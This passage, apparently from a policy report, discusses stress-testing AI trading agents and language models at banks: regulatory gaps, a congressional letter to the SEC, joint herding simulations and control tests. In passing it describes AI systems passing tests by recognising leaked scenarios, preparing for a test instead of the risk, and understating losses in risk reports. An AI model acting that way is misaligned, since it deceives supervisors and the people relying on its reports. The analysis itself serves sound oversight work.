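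However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about risk management still apply. As of July, the agencies were still planning to ask the industry about its use of generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

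Even if the guidance covered language models, outcomes analysis, one of its main tools, would help little with unprecedented events. It compares a model's outputs with what happened, and a new kind of crisis has no earlier outcomes to use. The guidance does suggest supplementing a model's output with other analysis, and a reverse test could help there.

Some brokers now let ordinary investors connect outside AI agents to their accounts. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives sent a letter with 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers and investment markets. The letter describes disclosures in which brokers state that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents. The companies that develop them have operated largely outside securities regulation, so it is unclear who would be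 responsible for stress-testing the agents.

Foster and Sherman asked whether the SEC had assessed the risks of herding among agents trained on similar data and of agents acting on false, outdated or manipulated information. They also asked about limits on order size and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress, and requested written answers by 31 July. Their letter contains no call for mandatory stress tests, but the SEC could hardly answer the question about herding without simulations or market-wide data.

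### Should AI scenarios be mandatory?

Those who think existing rules suffice can point out that these already make firms responsible for their models, whatever the technology. Few firms give agents broad autonomy, and a scenario written for this year's agents may be out of date by the time banks have run it. A mandatory test may also encourage firms, or their AI systems, as Danielsson warned, to prepare for the test instead of the risk.

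Language models add a new version of this problem. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing stress scenarios, which would let others repeat and criticise the tests. But published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass by recognising the test, much as Gemini recognised the 2013 hoax. A supervisor could publish the method and some examples but keep the next test's scenarios secret.

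The argument for mandatory tests is strongest for dangers that no single firm can see. A bank can check its own agent thoroughly without knowing that nine competitors use the same model with similar instructions. It also has little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits those competitors. Waiting until agents are widespread is risky because supervisors need time to develop a test, and Breeden expects the use of autonomous AI in trading could change quickly.

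These arguments support different kinds of test. If the main danger is that a bank misuses its own model, good enforcement of existing rules may be enough, at least in countries whose rules cover language models. But better enforcement at each firm would not reveal a danger that comes from many models acting together. The case for requiring firms to take part in a joint exercise is therefore stronger than the case for a fixed list of AI scenarios that each bank runs alone.

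### What a joint exercise could find

The Bank of England has run multi-round stress simulations, in which financial firms learn how others acted and then respond. The same format would work for language models. Suppose ten banks use similar models, each of which sells $1 billion of bonds after a shock and sells more if prices fall by over 3%. Suppose also that prices fall by 1% for every $2 billion sold. A bank that tests its model alone sees a fall of 0.5% and no further sales. In a joint exercise, the first round of sales lowers prices by 5%, so all ten models sell again in the second round.

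A supervisor is well placed to run this exercise because it can require firms to disclose their holdings, their borrowing and the models they use. It should run the models with the instructions, data and limits that the banks use in practice. Reading written descriptions is not a safe substitute for this, because the published code of some trading agents lacked protections that their papers described. The exercise could also test how long each bank takes to stop its agent and whether the bank can still operate without it.

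The assumed effect of sales on prices would remain a weak point. If prices fell by 1% for every $4 billion sold, the same first round would lower them by only 2.5% and the second round of sales would not happen. The supervisor would therefore need to repeat the exercise with a range of values for this effect.

### Mechanisms that are not on the list

Running more scenarios gives more confidence only about similar scenarios. If a model fails on 1% of the scenarios on a supervisor's list, 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A test with no failures is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate on that list is below 1%, but it places no limit on the failure rate for a mechanism missing from the list. A reverse stress test widens the search by starting from a loss, but someone still has to think of what could cause it.

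Supervisors can avoid part of this problem by testing the bank's controls directly. They can replace the model's output with a harmful instruction, such as an order to sell every share at once, and check whether the bank's systems block it. They don't need to know why a model might give that order, because the same limit on order size applies whether the cause is a fault in the model, a forged headline or a mechanism that no one has thought of.

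This works only for harm that has to pass through a control. A limit on each bank's orders may not prevent a crash if hundreds of banks place permitted orders in the same minute. A language model that understates a loss in a risk report places no order, so the bank would depend on someone questioning the figure before acting on it.
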